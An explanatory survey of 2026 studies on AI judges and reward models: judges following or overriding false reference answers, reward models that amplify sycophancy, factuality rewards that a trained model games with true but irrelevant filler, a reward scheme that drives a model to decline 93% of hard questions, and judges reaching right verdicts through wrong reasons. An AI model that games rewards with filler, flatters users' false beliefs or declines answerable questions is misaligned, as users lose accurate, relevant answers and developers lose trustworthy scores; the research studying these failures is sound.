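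*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones. Some replacements were random answers of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about football's best goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. Thirteen judge models then graded two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and the other matching the false reference.

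The researchers scored a judge as correct when it accepted the answer that matched the supplied reference and rejected the other. On SciQ's science questions, random replacements lowered GPT-4o's score from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

These scores combine two kinds of verdict. The next table separates them, and shows how often each judge passed false and true answers on SciQ when the reference was false:

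| Judge | Random error in reference: false answers passed | True answers passed | Plausible error in reference: false answers passed | True answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% | 76.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 94.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |

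GPT-4o usually rejected a false answer that matched a random false reference, but it also rejected the true answer, so a model under test would have lost the point whatever it answered. The Llama and Qwen judges passed many more true answers, but also most of the plausible false ones.

The researchers kept a plausible replacement only if none of the thirteen judges, including GPT-5, accepted it as the right answer when asked directly. GPT-5 still passed 99.8% of these false answers in the grading task, so its verdicts don't come from ignorance.

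The judges that didn't follow the reference were relying on their own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared. In one example, the false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it marked an answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

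Prompts helped only partly. With random replacements, telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66.2 points, because it gave the judge more opportunity to use information from outside the reference.

Lee and colleagues count it as a failure whenever a judge does not follow the false reference. They argue that facts change over time, that some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose, and that the judge's job is to apply the reference. As with supplied documents, following the reference is right when the reference is more reliable than the judge, for instance on events after the judge's training, or when a text settles the answer. Following it also matters when comparing models, because a judge that silently replaces parts of the answer key with its own answers gives an advantage to models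 that share those answers.

If the reference is wrong and a developer reads the score as accuracy, a judge that follows the reference this closely will lead the developer to accept false answers as true. GPT-5 would pass nearly every answer that repeated the error and fail nearly every correct one, but the study's measure would still put its grading accuracy at 95% or higher. If its verdicts were used as rewards, they would train a model to make the same error.

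A judge can help find such errors when it rejects answers that match the reference. With the plausible replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected 39.5% of the answers that matched a false reference but only 0.9% of those that matched a correct one. If 2% of the references in an answer key were wrong in a similarly plausible way, about 47% of the matching answers GPT-4o rejected would have a wrong reference, so it would be worth having a person check them. GPT-5 rejected only 0.2% and 0.1% of the same two groups, so checking its rejections would expose almost none of the errors. A developer whose judge follows the reference this closely could ask it separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference is true.

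### Rewards for agreeing with the user

A user's stated belief is also part of the context. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm that belief even when it conflicts with the facts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how sycophancy can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on the scores of a reward model. If the people comparing answers favour those that match the user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. The paper proves that optimising for the reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

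Suppose a user states a myth and a model agrees with it in 20% of its samples. If the reward model scores agreement above every correction, picking the best of $n$ samples gives the user a sycophantic answer with probability $1-0.8^n$, which is 20% for one sample, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen. This holds even if the reward model prefers agreement only slightly, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

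*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on questions where they scored the right option highest when no user opinion was given. It then added a user's suggestion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the user suggested the right answer, the models should still have preferred it every time, but even the best two sometimes failed to. So even a correct opinion from a user can distort the scores.

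The researchers also tried to remove the bias by changing the models' activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is hard to avoid if users are usually right, because agreement with them is evidence that an answer is true. A reward model needs its own knowledge of the subject to tell when a user is wrong.

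*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that language models give too much weight to claims in the context in general, and that a user's opinion is one such claim. If so, some deference to users may have nothing to do with pleasing them. The paper added an endorsement of a wrong answer to factual questions and varied who endorsed it. Models deferred to other sources as well as to users, and deferred more when the prompt described the source as more accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. The tests used models that write answers, so they don't show how reward models score those answers.

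A theoretical paper, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), finds that an AI system can have an incentive to flatter users even when nobody rewards agreement. In its model, a company wants its system to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Answers close to a user's own view therefore get less scrutiny, which creates an incentive to shift answers towards that view. Checking every answer equally removes that incentive but creates an incentive to give bolder answers than the system's knowledge supports. If the model is right, developers couldn't eliminate sycophancy just by removing rewards for agreement.

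### Rewards for supported claims

Developers can avoid people's preferences by rewarding a model for claims that a search supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods of training for factuality and examined their rewards. One of them, FactGRPO, has a program extract $T$ claims from an answer and count the $S$ claims that the evidence supports. The main part of its reward is

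$$\frac{S}{1+T}.$$

This resembles the faithfulness scores used for retrieved documents, with the web as the source. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also makes longer answers score higher when the share of supported claims stays the same.

Suppose a biography makes four claims about its subject and the evidence supports two. The reward is 2/5, or 0.40. If the model adds ten true statements about something else, the reward doubles to 12/15, or 0.80. If it drops the biography and gives 13 true statements about something else, the reward is 13/14, or 0.93.

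The trained model did almost exactly this when asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information on him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. This answer scored 0.93. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

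FactGRPO also has a relevance reward, but it adds at most 0.1. Amatya and colleagues left this reward out of the run that produced the two answers above. When they trained again with the full reward, the results were similar, and the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

It is less clear that training taught the model to use this filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained some, which was at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The researchers trained it for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original amount, and the average reward hardly rose. Their experiment shows that filler can raise the reward, but a longer run would be needed to show how far a model would exploit it.

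None of the five methods clearly made the model more factual. The researchers trained the same 8B Llama model with each method and compared it with the untrained model on two short-answer and two long-answer tests. The only significant improvements were a small one with FactGRPO and one with FAITH, but the model trained with FAITH wrote biographies that averaged three words.

Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, an attempt scores $2p-(1-p) = 3p-1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below 2/3. On 500 hard questions, the developers' trained model declined 93.0% of the time, up from 10.2% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers also fell, from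 about 440 to 33, so a user who mainly fears false statements might still prefer the trained model.

These scores also depend heavily on where the program looks for evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers.

Two of the researchers audited 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims the program had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. But they worked from the search results and followed a rule not to use their own knowledge, so the 97% measures how often the search results supported the accepted claims, not how often those claims were true.

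### Checking a judge's reasons

Some reward models write out reasons before they give a verdict, so developers can check whether the reasons are good. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred the same response as a human expert. The larger model, o3, correctly wrote that the other response was too long and never mentioned the product's name. The smaller one praised the winning response for its emoji and for its heading, which said that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't check whether they were.

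*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often picked the better of two responses while giving a flawed critique, but rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. The paper attributes this difference to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has many, so bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one, whereas a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. Lewis's argument about witnesses also depends on there being many possible answers.

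Wang and colleagues measured the quality of a judge's reasons by comparing them with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation of a comparison between responses into separate points, and a language model matched the judge's reasons to these points one to one. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the judge also made. In the example above, o3 scored 3 out of 4 and o3-mini scored 0.

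The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. Some models with nearly equal verdict accuracy had very different scores for their reasons. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but it gives no evidence that the models intended to deceive anyone.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. On the experts' comparisons, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The reward for correct verdicts was almost the same as in training that also rewarded good reasons, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would not have noticed the decline.

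The researchers then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons, so that a judge needed both. This raised rationale consistency to 0.37. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it also raised the 30B judge's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on one benchmark and from 75.7% to 82.0% on another. The second benchmark includes questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so the judge that gave better reasons also seems to have become more accurate on questions with right answers. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.

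The improvement in reasons carried over only slightly to creative writing, where a different group of people had written the explanations. The score there was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after training on verdicts and 0.25 after training on both.

Rationale consistency, like a reference-based judge, compares one text with another. If the experts overlooked a false statement, a judge that caught it would get no credit. The method also can't show whether the reasons a judge gives led to its verdict. But it tests more than the judge's choice between two responses, and anyone can check the most useful human points, such as "this response exceeds 100 characters", by counting. Writing these points takes expert time, and Wang and colleagues say that models can't yet replace people here because even the strongest ones reproduce so few of the human reasons.
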